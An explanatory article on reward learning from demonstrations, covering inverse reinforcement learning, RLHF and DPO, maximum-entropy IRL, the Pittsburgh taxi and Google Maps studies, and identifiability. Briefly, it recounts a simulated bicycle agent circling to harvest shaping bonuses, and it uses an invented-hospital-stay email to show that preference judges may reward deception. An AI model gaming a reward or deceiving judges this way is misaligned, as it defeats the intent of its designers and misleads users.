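# Learning rewards from demonstrations alone, without human preference labels

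## Demonstrations, preference labels and reward functions

In reward learning from demonstrations, a machine learning program infers a rule for scoring behaviour from recorded examples of good behaviour. Developers then train a system to score well under that rule. Computer scientists have worked on the idea since the late 1990s, mostly under the name inverse reinforcement learning. Chatbot developers have usually obtained their scoring rules by showing people two outputs of a model and asking which is better. Since 2024, several research groups have gone back to demonstrations to learn rewards for language models.

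An example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), shows the difference between demonstrations and preference labels. A student asks a language model how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. Answer A advises the student to apologise, explain the delay and name a new deadline. Answer B tells the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. Suppose there is also an answer C, a courteous email that invents a stay in hospital.

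A demonstration is a recorded example of behaviour offered as good. Here it consists of the prompt and answer A. The demonstrator is whoever produced A, which may be a person or a stronger language model. In other settings, a demonstration might be a driven route or the movements of a robot arm. The example here does not include B or C, so a reader cannot tell whether the demonstrator thought of them or how much worse they would have been.

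A preference label consists of a prompt, two outputs A and B, and an annotator's judgement that A is better. It therefore includes a rejected output, which a demonstration lacks. But it shows only that the annotator judged A better than B. An annotator given two bad outputs still has to pick one, and the label doesn't record that both were bad.

The systems that learn from such data are policies, rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The model builds an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as a decision process in which the situation is the text so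 far, the action is the next token, and each chosen token is appended to the text. This process lacks a reward function, the rule that scores behaviour and that training then tries to maximise. The rules of Go determine who has won, but no such rule exists for a tactful email, so developers have to get the score from data. A reward model is a network trained to serve as the reward function, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number.

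### From the data to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard procedure for language models, uses both demonstrations and preference labels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual three phases of RLHF.

It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to give demonstrated answers high probability. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

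$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the set. Nothing enters this formula except the demonstrated answers. B and C lose probability only because all the probabilities must sum to one and A has taken more of the total. In control tasks such as driving the same method has the name behavioural cloning.

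Next comes the reward model. The SFT model writes pairs of answers, people label which of each pair is better, and developers fit a reward $r(x,y)$ to the labels. To do that they need an assumption that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. Put another way, each of the two answers wins with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.

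The predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If A has reward 2 and B has reward 0, the formula predicts that people choose A about 88% of the time. If the rewards are equal, it predicts that they choose at random. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible.

The last phase is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability towards the answers that scored well. The objective is expected reward minus a penalty:

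$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the SFT model at the start of this phase. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy has moved from it. It is the average, over the new policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference model's, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

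This objective has an exact solution, and much of the later work on demonstrations depends on it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The formula divides the reward by $\beta$, takes the exponential, and multiplies the result by the probability that the reference model gave to the answer. It then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over every possible answer to the prompt, so that the probabilities sum to one.

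Suppose A, B and C are the only answers, the reference model gives them probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%, and their rewards are 2, 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives A 59%, B 5% and C 36%. Halving $\beta$ raises A to 81%. With $\beta = 10$, the penalty dominates, so A gets only 33% and the policy hardly differs from the reference model. C keeps a sizable share in all three cases because it started at 50% and has the middle reward.

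With three answers anyone can compute $Z(x)$ by hand. Real prompts have too many possible answers for that, which is why the third phase of RLHF works by trial and error on sampled text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids the difficulty by turning the solution round to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

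The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so the term cancels. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the log-ratio is 0.67 for A and −1.33 for B; neither is the original reward, but the gap between them is 2, as it should be. A developer can therefore put the log-ratios into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy on the preference labels directly:

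$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose, $y_l$ the one they rejected, and $s_\theta(y)$ stands for $\beta$ times the log-ratio of answer $y$, with the model in training in the place of $\pi^*$. DPO thus merges the second and third phases of RLHF into one. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. SFT normally still comes first, and DPO needs preference labels exactly as RLHF does. It saves computation and leaves the demand for human judgements where it was.

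### Why want a reward at all

Even when demonstrations are good enough to copy with SFT, a reward function is useful because it can score answers that no demonstrator wrote and pick the best of twenty drafts. The probabilities of a policy trained only to copy demonstrations reflect how often people write something, which is a poor guide to how good it is. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to identify the misconception, but it shouldn't state it as true in half of its answers on the subject.

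A reward also allows training on prompts without human-written answers, because it can score answers the model writes itself. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that RLHF outperforms SFT both because the reward model generalises and because the policy learns from text it generated itself. This is a hypothesis, and it does not specify how much each factor contributes.

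A reward can still be useful when circumstances change. Someone who only copies a commuter's turns is lost when a road closes, but someone who understands that the commuter wants to arrive quickly and avoid tolls can plan another route. The reward carries over only if it captures what the demonstrator wanted and not some accident of the old roads. A reward can also be inspected. If it is a short list of weights, such as one for time and one for tolls, a person can read it and object. A reward model for language has no such list, and inspecting it mostly means feeding it answers and looking at the scores. Still, it takes only two queries to compare its scores for the invented hospital stay and the honest apology.

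### Compounding error

Roboticists had another reason to distrust copying. A policy trained on demonstrations learns what to do in the situations the demonstrator reached, but once it acts, its own actions affect which situations come next. For example, a driving policy that steers slightly wide ends up near the edge of the road, where the human driver never was. The demonstrations don't show how to get back, so the policy is more likely to make another mistake.

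Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on how bad this can get. Let $T$ be the number of steps in the task, and let the loss at each step be between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the copy departs from the demonstrator's action, measured in the situations the demonstrator encounters. Then the copy's total loss exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$. The bound grows with the square of the task's length because the first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps and may spoil up to $T$ steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the bound allows an extra loss of 10, equivalent to 10 steps at the maximum loss. If each mistake affected only one step, the figure would be 0.1.

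This worst case can occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to problems in which the gap between the learner's performance and the demonstrator's grows with the square of the horizon $T$. In DAgger, the paper's remedy, the learner acts, the demonstrator says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner is retrained with those answers added to the data. The gap then grows in proportion to $T$, provided that a demonstrator who took over after a mistake could recover quickly. On a cliff road, where one mistake ruins the rest of the journey, the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger also needs a demonstrator who stays available and can answer for situations they would never have got into. Without further help from the demonstrator, a reward function can score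 the learner's behaviour wherever the learner ends up, but it too may be wrong in places the demonstrator never visited.

Language models also build on their own earlier output, and Zeng and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, cite the quadratic bound from 2010 as a reason to think SFT makes poor use of demonstrations. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, a 2026 paper on web-browsing agents that learn from a stronger model's demonstrations, repeats the argument. However, in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) restate a 2024 theorem that if some setting of the model could reproduce the demonstrator exactly, ordinary next-token training closes the gap as demonstrations accumulate, at a rate that does not depend on the length of the text. The two results are compatible because Ross and Bagnell fix the error per step and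 bound the total error that can result, while the newer theorem bounds the error over the whole sequence for a given number of demonstrations.

This guarantee depends on the model being expressive enough. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that when it is not, as when a small model copies a large one, errors can again grow with length, and no training objective that adds up losses token by token avoids this entirely. The guarantee also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, which nobody can guarantee for a large neural network. In the tutorial, Zeng and colleagues say they know of no study of how missing that minimum affects performance.

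There are fewer measurements of compounding error than arguments about it. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) had a model of trading messages continue 4,096 message histories from its own output. The model's divergence from the real data was 3.1 times as large over the last 25 messages as over the first 25. This shows error compounding in one model of one kind of data, but does not test whether the growth is quadratic. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents on long tasks, treats steady accumulation of independent errors as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed; long runs tend either to go fine or to derail badly. Compounding error is a weak reason to prefer learning a reward over copying the demonstrations when the answer is as short as the email to the professor, but a stronger one when an agent takes hundreds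 of steps.

### Can demonstrations do it alone?

RLHF already uses demonstrations in its first phase, but only for the model to copy. In their 2025 paper, Zeng and colleagues ask whether developers could also learn the reward from the same data and so do without preference labels. Any saving would depend on the relative cost of demonstrations and labels. The paper stresses the cost and complexity of collecting good preference data, yet their 2026 tutorial describes demonstrations as typically the more expensive of the two. The approach is most attractive where good demonstrations already exist.

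Learning a reward function from demonstrations is hard because they don't include a rejected answer. Suppose the demonstration is an honest apology, and the alternative is an excuse about an invented hospital stay. One reward function gives the apology 2 and the excuse 1, while another gives them 2 and −5, and both fit the demonstration. To choose between them, a method must either assume something about how the demonstrator picks answers or supply the comparison itself, for instance by treating the model's own attempts as worse than the demonstration.

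It is a separate question whether the result is as well aligned as a system trained on preference labels. Alignment here means, roughly, that the system produces what its users intend or prefer, without side effects such as deception. Researchers often measure it by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a human or model judge prefers one system's answer to another's. Because a win rate counts preference judgements, it favours systems trained on judgements of that kind. A judge who does not know that the student was never in hospital may well prefer C.

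## Finding a reward that explains expert behaviour, 1998 to 2008

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates the task as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given a model of its environment and measurements of what it senses and how it behaves in a variety of circumstances. Economists had already spent years inferring people's preferences from sequences of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and finds that they independently developed much the same mathematics.

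The earliest inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms assumed a perfect demonstrator. By 2008, researchers instead assumed one who tends to choose better options but often chooses worse ones.

### Rewards that make the expert optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) began by describing every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. They worked with Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of situations (states), a set of actions, and, for each action $a$, a table $P_a$ of the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Each state $s$ has a reward $R(s)$, whose value is multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ below one for each step into the future.

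Label the actions so that the expert's choice in every state has the name $a_1$. If the expert carries on in this way, the total discounted reward to come from each state, $V$, equals the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next:

$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The expert is optimal if no other action would lead, on average, to states of higher value. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction from 2018, gives the resulting condition, which must hold in every state and for every other action $a$:

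$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0$$

Everything here except $R$ comes from the model of the environment and the expert's policy, so the condition is a list of linear inequalities that the rewards must satisfy. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them because it makes both sides zero, and under it every policy is optimal. Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one hardly helps, as Vaidyanath explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of notes on the paper, because this rules out zero but still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero.

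Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among the rewards that pass: choose the one with the largest gap between the value of the expert's action and that of the next best action, summed over the states. The rule needs a limit on the size of the rewards, because doubling them all would otherwise double the gap. Ng and Russell also subtracted a penalty proportional to the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which pushes the reward in most states to zero and leaves a simpler explanation. Linear programming, a standard and efficient technique, can find the best reward under these rules.

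A commuter's choice among three routes to work illustrates what the margin rule contributes. Route A takes 20 minutes and has no toll, route B takes 12 minutes and has a 4-dollar toll, and route C takes 16 minutes and has a 1-dollar toll. Suppose the commuter always takes C, and the reward depends only on minutes and dollars. Choosing C over A implies that saving 4 minutes is worth at least 1 dollar, and choosing C over B implies that saving another 4 minutes is worth at most 3 dollars. The commuter's behaviour therefore fits any value of time between 15 and 45 dollars an hour. If neither weight may exceed 1 in absolute value, the margin rule selects 30 dollars an hour, although the behaviour fits 20 equally well. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell with noticing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward.

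### Equal performance without the true reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid this difficulty for anyone who mainly wants a policy. Both of them could drive competently, they wrote, but neither believed he could write down how much a safe following distance should count against speed or staying in lane. They assumed that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer can list, such as which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something:

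$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the list of feature values in state $s$ and $w$ is the unknown list of weights. Now add up each feature over time, with discounting, and average over the journeys that a policy $\pi$ produces. Abbeel and Ng call the result the policy's feature expectations, $\mu(\pi)$. Since the reward is linear, the expected total reward of the policy is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. The difference between a learner and the expert $E$ is then at most

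$$|\,w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E\,| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|$$

If the weights have length at most one and the learner's feature expectations are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, the learner's performance is also within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. This holds for all such weights, including the expert's true ones. A learner whose trips average the same minutes and tolls as a commuter's does exactly as well as the commuter, whether the commuter values an hour at 15 dollars or 45.

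Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and searches for such a policy in rounds. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is below $\varepsilon$, it stops. Otherwise it uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. A designer can then inspect the collection and pick a policy, or a program can mix the policies by choosing one at random before each journey, so that the average features match the expert's. The weights in the last round need not resemble the expert's.

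Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 regions, a few of which had rewards. The method came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than three methods that copied actions. The comparison favoured IRL because 64 weights described the reward completely, while a full policy needs an action for each of 16,384 cells.

They also built a driving simulator in which the learner's car moved faster than all the others and sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style, avoiding collisions came first, and the algorithm found a negative weight on collisions. In the "nasty" style, the aim was to hit as many cars as possible. The demonstrator was in collision about 12% of the time and the learned policy about 13%, and the weight on collisions was positive. The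 method reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour, whether good or bad. The weights were only roughly right. The nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left one, but the learned weights for the two lanes were nearly equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077.

A single two-minute drive was enough for each style, far less data than the paper's theorem gives as sufficient. For 15 features, the theorem says about 19,000 demonstrated journeys are enough to keep the error within a tenth of the largest possible total reward, with 95% confidence. The list of features is a more serious limit, because if the expert cares about something missing from it, the guarantee weakens in proportion to what the listed features fail to capture.

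### An expert who makes mistakes

Real commuters don't always take the same route. Suppose this one takes A on 22% of days, B on 40% and C on 38%. A perfectly optimal commuter would use all three only if they were equally good. A and B tie if an hour is worth 30 dollars, but A and C tie if it is worth 15. All three can tie only if time and money have no weight, so assuming perfect optimality again gives a reward of zero.

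Ramachandran and Amir replaced it with a demonstrator who is more likely to take an action the better it is. Let $Q^*(s,a;R)$ be the total reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly afterwards, if the reward function is $R$. They assumed

$$P(a \mid s, R) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\alpha\, Q^*(s,a;R)\big)$$

Such a demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, meaning it chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of $\alpha$ times the option's reward, where $\alpha$ is a rationality parameter. With $\alpha = 0$ the demonstrator picks at random, and as $\alpha$ grows it gets closer to always choosing the option with the highest reward. The Bradley-Terry formula in RLHF models an annotator's choice between two answers in the same way.

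With this assumption, every demonstrated action is evidence for some rewards and against others. Bayes' theorem combines the evidence with a prior, a distribution that expresses what the designer believed before seeing any behaviour:

$$P(R \mid \text{demonstrations}) \;\propto\; P(R)\,\exp\Big(\alpha \sum_i Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)\Big)$$

Bayesian IRL thus keeps a distribution over reward functions, whereas Ng and Russell picked one. For the commuter who always takes C, it could spread probability over values from 15 to 45 dollars instead of settling on 30. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a designer who needs a single policy should average the rewards over this distribution and find the best policy for that average. They also showed that Ng and Russell's method is a special case. When the expert is perfect and the expert's policy is fully known, that method returns the most probable reward under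 a prior in which most rewards are likely to be near zero.

The distribution is too complicated to calculate exactly, so Ramachandran and Amir drew samples from it. They tested the method on random problems of 10 to 1,000 states, with simulated demonstrators who had either stopped learning early or looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Its estimates of the reward, and the policies based on them, came substantially closer to the truth than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm. They could make this comparison because they knew the simulated demonstrators' true reward, which isn't known for people.

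### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from Abbeel and Ng's feature matching and asked which of the many matching policies to prefer. In the commuter example, a route D that takes 16 minutes and has a 2 dollar toll would be exactly halfway between A and B in both time and toll. Moving ten trips from A and ten from B to D would change neither average, so feature matching can't distinguish these patterns of travel.

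Their answer was to choose the distribution over routes that matches the averages and is otherwise as even as possible. Entropy, $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)$, measures evenness. Here $\zeta$ is a complete route and $f_\zeta$ lists its feature totals. The distribution has to satisfy

$$\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\, f_\zeta = \tilde f$$

where $\tilde f$ is the demonstrator's average. The standard way to maximise something under constraints is to attach a multiplier to each constraint. With multipliers $\theta$ for the features and $\lambda$ for the requirement that probabilities sum to one, setting the derivative with respect to $P(\zeta)$ to zero gives

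$$-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta\cdot f_\zeta + \lambda = 0$$

and therefore

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\zeta'}\exp(\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'})$$

The multipliers $\theta$ are reward weights. Routes with equal reward have equal probability, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a route's probability by about 2.7. Assuming nothing beyond the averages therefore leads to a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator who chooses among whole routes. The best policy under RLHF's KL penalty has the same exponential form, multiplied by the reference model's probabilities.

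To find the weights, one makes the demonstrated routes as probable as possible. Their average log-probability and its gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights, are

$$L(\theta)=\theta\cdot\tilde f-\log Z(\theta), \qquad \nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\,f_\zeta$$

The gradient is the demonstrator's average features minus the model's. If the model's drivers pay more in tolls than the real ones, training lowers the weight on tolls. When the two averages are equal, the gradient is zero and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal performance applies. If each action has only one possible outcome, as a turn at a junction does, $L$ has no local maxima below the global maximum where training could get stuck.

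A city has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all routes there from each junction. The ratios of these sums give the probability of each turn. A second pass runs forwards from the origin and counts how often the model's drivers use each road, which is all that is needed to compute the gradient.

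The maximum entropy model treats the commuter as choosing among whole routes, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's demonstrator chooses turn by turn. If one road at a fork leads straight to the destination, the other later splits in two, and all three routes are equally good, the turn-by-turn model gives the single road 50% and the others 25% each, while maximum entropy gives each a third. But maximum entropy also behaves oddly when a route is duplicated. If the city builds a second road beside B with the same time and toll, the predicted share of the commuter's trips on the two roads is 57%, up from 40% on B alone, though the commuter's tastes haven't changed.

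### The value of the commuter's time

With routes A, B and C, anyone can find the weights by hand. Dividing the probabilities of two routes cancels $Z$, so the logarithm of the ratio equals the difference in their rewards. B is 8 minutes shorter than A and costs 4 dollars more. C is 4 minutes shorter than A and costs 1 dollar more. The shares of 22%, 40% and 38% therefore give two equations:

$$-8\,\theta_{\text{min}} + 4\,\theta_{\text{toll}} = \log\frac{40}{22} \approx 0.60$$

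$$-4\,\theta_{\text{min}} + \theta_{\text{toll}} = \log\frac{38}{22} \approx 0.55$$

The solution is about −0.2 per minute and −0.25 per dollar. The commuter therefore values a minute at 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 dollars, or about 48 dollars an hour.

Gradient training reaches the same result, though not directly. With both weights at zero, the model uses each route a third of the time and averages 16 minutes and 1.67 dollars in tolls. The commuter averages 15.28 minutes and 1.98 dollars. The first step makes the weight on minutes negative, as it should, but the weight on tolls positive, because the commuter pays more in tolls than someone choosing at random. As the weight on minutes becomes more negative, the model starts to use route B more often than the commuter does, and the weight on tolls then falls below zero.

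If the data covered only routes A and B, we would have only the first equation, and any pair of weights that satisfied it would fit perfectly. Weights of −0.2 per minute and −0.25 per dollar imply that an hour is worth 48 dollars to the commuter, −0.1 and −0.05 imply 120, and −0.5 and −0.85 imply about 35. A weight of −0.075 per minute and zero per dollar also fits, and would mean the commuter doesn't mind tolls. More days of data on the same two routes can't show which pair is right. That requires a third route that trades time against money at a different rate.

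Even with all three routes, the overall size of the weights is ambiguous. A commuter with weights half as large and a rationality parameter twice as large would travel in the same way. This scaling doesn't change the 48 dollars, because that figure is a ratio.

The formula also doesn't explain why the commuter takes A on 22% of days. Ramachandran and Amir would treat those trips as imperfect choices. In the economists' version, described by Rawat and Rust, the commuter always picks the best option but acts partly on things the observer can't see, such as a parcel to collect on the way. With a suitable assumption about how these hidden reasons vary, both accounts give the same choice probabilities. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, point out that methods with different assumptions about the demonstrator are in effect estimating different reward functions from the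 same behaviour. Systematic biases in the demonstrator are a further problem.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues applied maximum-entropy IRL to real drivers. They collected location data from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and matched it to a map of over 300,000 road segments around Pittsburgh. They divided the data into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained the model on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on 7,403. To describe each route, they used 22 features based on the miles driven on different types of road and the number of different types of turn.

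Each method had to predict the route of a test trip from its start and end. Choosing the fastest route matched 72.4% of the distance driven. A max-margin method, which seeks weights that score the demonstrated route above the alternatives by a margin, matched 75.3%. The turn-by-turn model from Bayesian IRL matched 77.7% when Ziebart and colleagues used its weights to find the route with the highest total reward, and maximum entropy matched 78.8%. The shares of trips on which at least 90% of the distance matched were, in the same order, 43.1%, 46.6%, 50.8% and 53.0%.

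Maximum entropy had a statistically significant but small advantage over the turn-by-turn model. Its advantage was larger in estimating how likely a route was. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the drivers' actual routes was nearly three times the turn-by-turn model's. Almost half of the trips still departed from the best prediction by more than a tenth of their length. The features didn't include weather or time of day, so the model couldn't represent a driver who avoids a road only in rush hour.

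### Google Maps

Fifteen years later, Barnes and colleagues at Google applied the same family of methods to the world's roads in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). They trained on 110 million routes over a network of about 200 million states, and Google used the learned rewards to serve route requests. As of August 2026, Rawat and Rust knew of no larger published real-world application of IRL.

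The team had a practical reason to learn a reward rather than copy turns. The correct turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a table of turns needs separate entries for every destination, whereas one set of road costs works for all of them. Google can calculate the costs in advance, store them, and use a fast search to find the lowest-cost route on request.

Barnes and colleagues' algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), combines the assumptions of the earlier methods. It treats the driver as Boltzmann-rational over all paths for the next $H$ steps and as following the single best path after that. RHIP becomes a max-margin method when $H=0$, Bayesian IRL when $H=1$, and maximum entropy IRL when $H$ is unlimited. It was most accurate at $H=10$, where it also trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people weigh the next few turns carefully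 and approximate the rest.

The main measure was the share of test trips on which the predicted route matched the driver's exactly. In nine test cities, the fastest route matched 40.3% of car trips. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.7%. The learned rewards gave these percentages:

| Method | Linear reward | Neural network plus a weight for each road segment |
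|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | 42.4 | 46.8 |
| Bayesian IRL | 45.2 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 50.1 |
| RHIP | 45.5 | 50.3 |

With a linear reward, assuming that drivers always take the best route did no better than using hand-tuned penalties. Allowing for imperfect drivers added about three points, and the exact form of the imperfection mattered much less. The team counted differences as significant at p-values below 0.122, a looser threshold than the customary 0.05. A richer reward function added about five points for RHIP, more than any refinement of the driver model.

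Worldwide, RHIP raised exact matches for cars from 42.8% with the hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%, a relative improvement of 15.9%. The average overlap between predicted and actual car routes rose less, from 69.1% to 72.1%. For mopeds and scooters, the paper reports a relative improvement of 24.1% in exact matches, but this figure covers only the nine cities because worldwide data was unavailable.

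Some of the gain came from correcting map errors. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive reward for that segment. This helps drivers in Nottingham, but it corrects only one database entry and doesn't help predict what drivers want on roads the model hasn't seen. The models for particular regions also did worse when the team tried them in other regions.

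The demonstrations came from people using the app's navigation mode, which had already suggested a route, so their behaviour probably reflects Google's earlier recommendations as well as their own preferences. Drivers who followed a poor suggestion still count as demonstrators, so the model can score an exact match by predicting a poor route.

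## How much of a reward behaviour can reveal: results from 1999 to 2026

The commuter's three routes showed the value of an hour but not the overall size of the weights, and recording more trips would not have helped. Identifiability is the extent to which unlimited data would determine a reward function if the assumptions about the demonstrator were true. Theorists who study it assume the observer has unlimited demonstrations and knows exactly how the demonstrator turns rewards into choices. No real observer has either, so their results are upper limits on what a method can learn.

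### Potential shaping

The oldest of these results comes from attempts to speed up reinforcement learning with hints. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it extra reward for moving closer. Klassen (2016) recounts in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the bicycle went round in circles near the starting point. The program earned a bonus on the half of each circle that approached the goal and received no penalty on the half that led away.

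Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that the slides explain, worked out which bonuses are safe. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A move to a state with higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back loses it. Over a whole journey, these additions cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state. (If there is no discounting, the final state must have potential zero.) Every journey from the same start changes in value by the same amount, so the best one remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that the only other change that keeps the best behaviour the same in every environment is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

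This guarantee is useful to a designer, but it is an obstacle to someone inferring a reward, because $R$ and $R'$ produce the same behaviour. Suppose a commuter can take two roads to the office. The left road takes 5 minutes to a village and another 10 to the office. The right road takes 10 minutes to a bridge and another 2 to the office. The true reward is minus the number of minutes, without discounting. The potential is −6 at the village, 7 at the bridge, and zero at home and the office.

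| Stage | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left road to the village | −5 | −11 |
| Village to the office | −10 | −4 |
| Right road to the bridge | −10 | −3 |
| Bridge to the office | −2 | −9 |

The trip through the village totals −15 in both columns, and the trip over the bridge totals −12. Under either reward, a perfect commuter turns right, and a Boltzmann-rational commuter with a rationality parameter of 1 turns right on 95% of days. But the shaped reward makes the right road look much better than the left one, even though the right road takes twice as long.

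### What one environment can settle

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward that fits a given pattern of behaviour. Their demonstrator maximises total reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of the choices, much as in maximum-entropy IRL, so a larger $\lambda$ means more random behaviour. Let $\pi(a\mid s)$ be the demonstrator's policy and $T(s'\mid s,a)$ the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Pick any function $v$ of the state. Exactly one reward then fits the behaviour and makes $v(s)$ the value of being in state $s$:

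$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

The observer learns $\pi$ from the demonstrations but nothing about $v$. In the commuter example, the true reward gives the village a value of −10 and the bridge −2, while the shaped reward gives them −4 and −9. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions in each, the reward has 400 numbers. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so behaviour supplies only 300 independent numbers. The remaining 100 are the values of $v$, one for each state.

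Setting $v$ to zero leaves $\lambda \log \pi(a\mid s)$, so the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy is a valid reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from this observation and proves that every reward in the family gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. With unlimited data, therefore, inferring a reward has no advantage over copying the demonstrator's probabilities in the original environment. Inferring a reward is useful when data are limited or when the reward will be used in a different environment.

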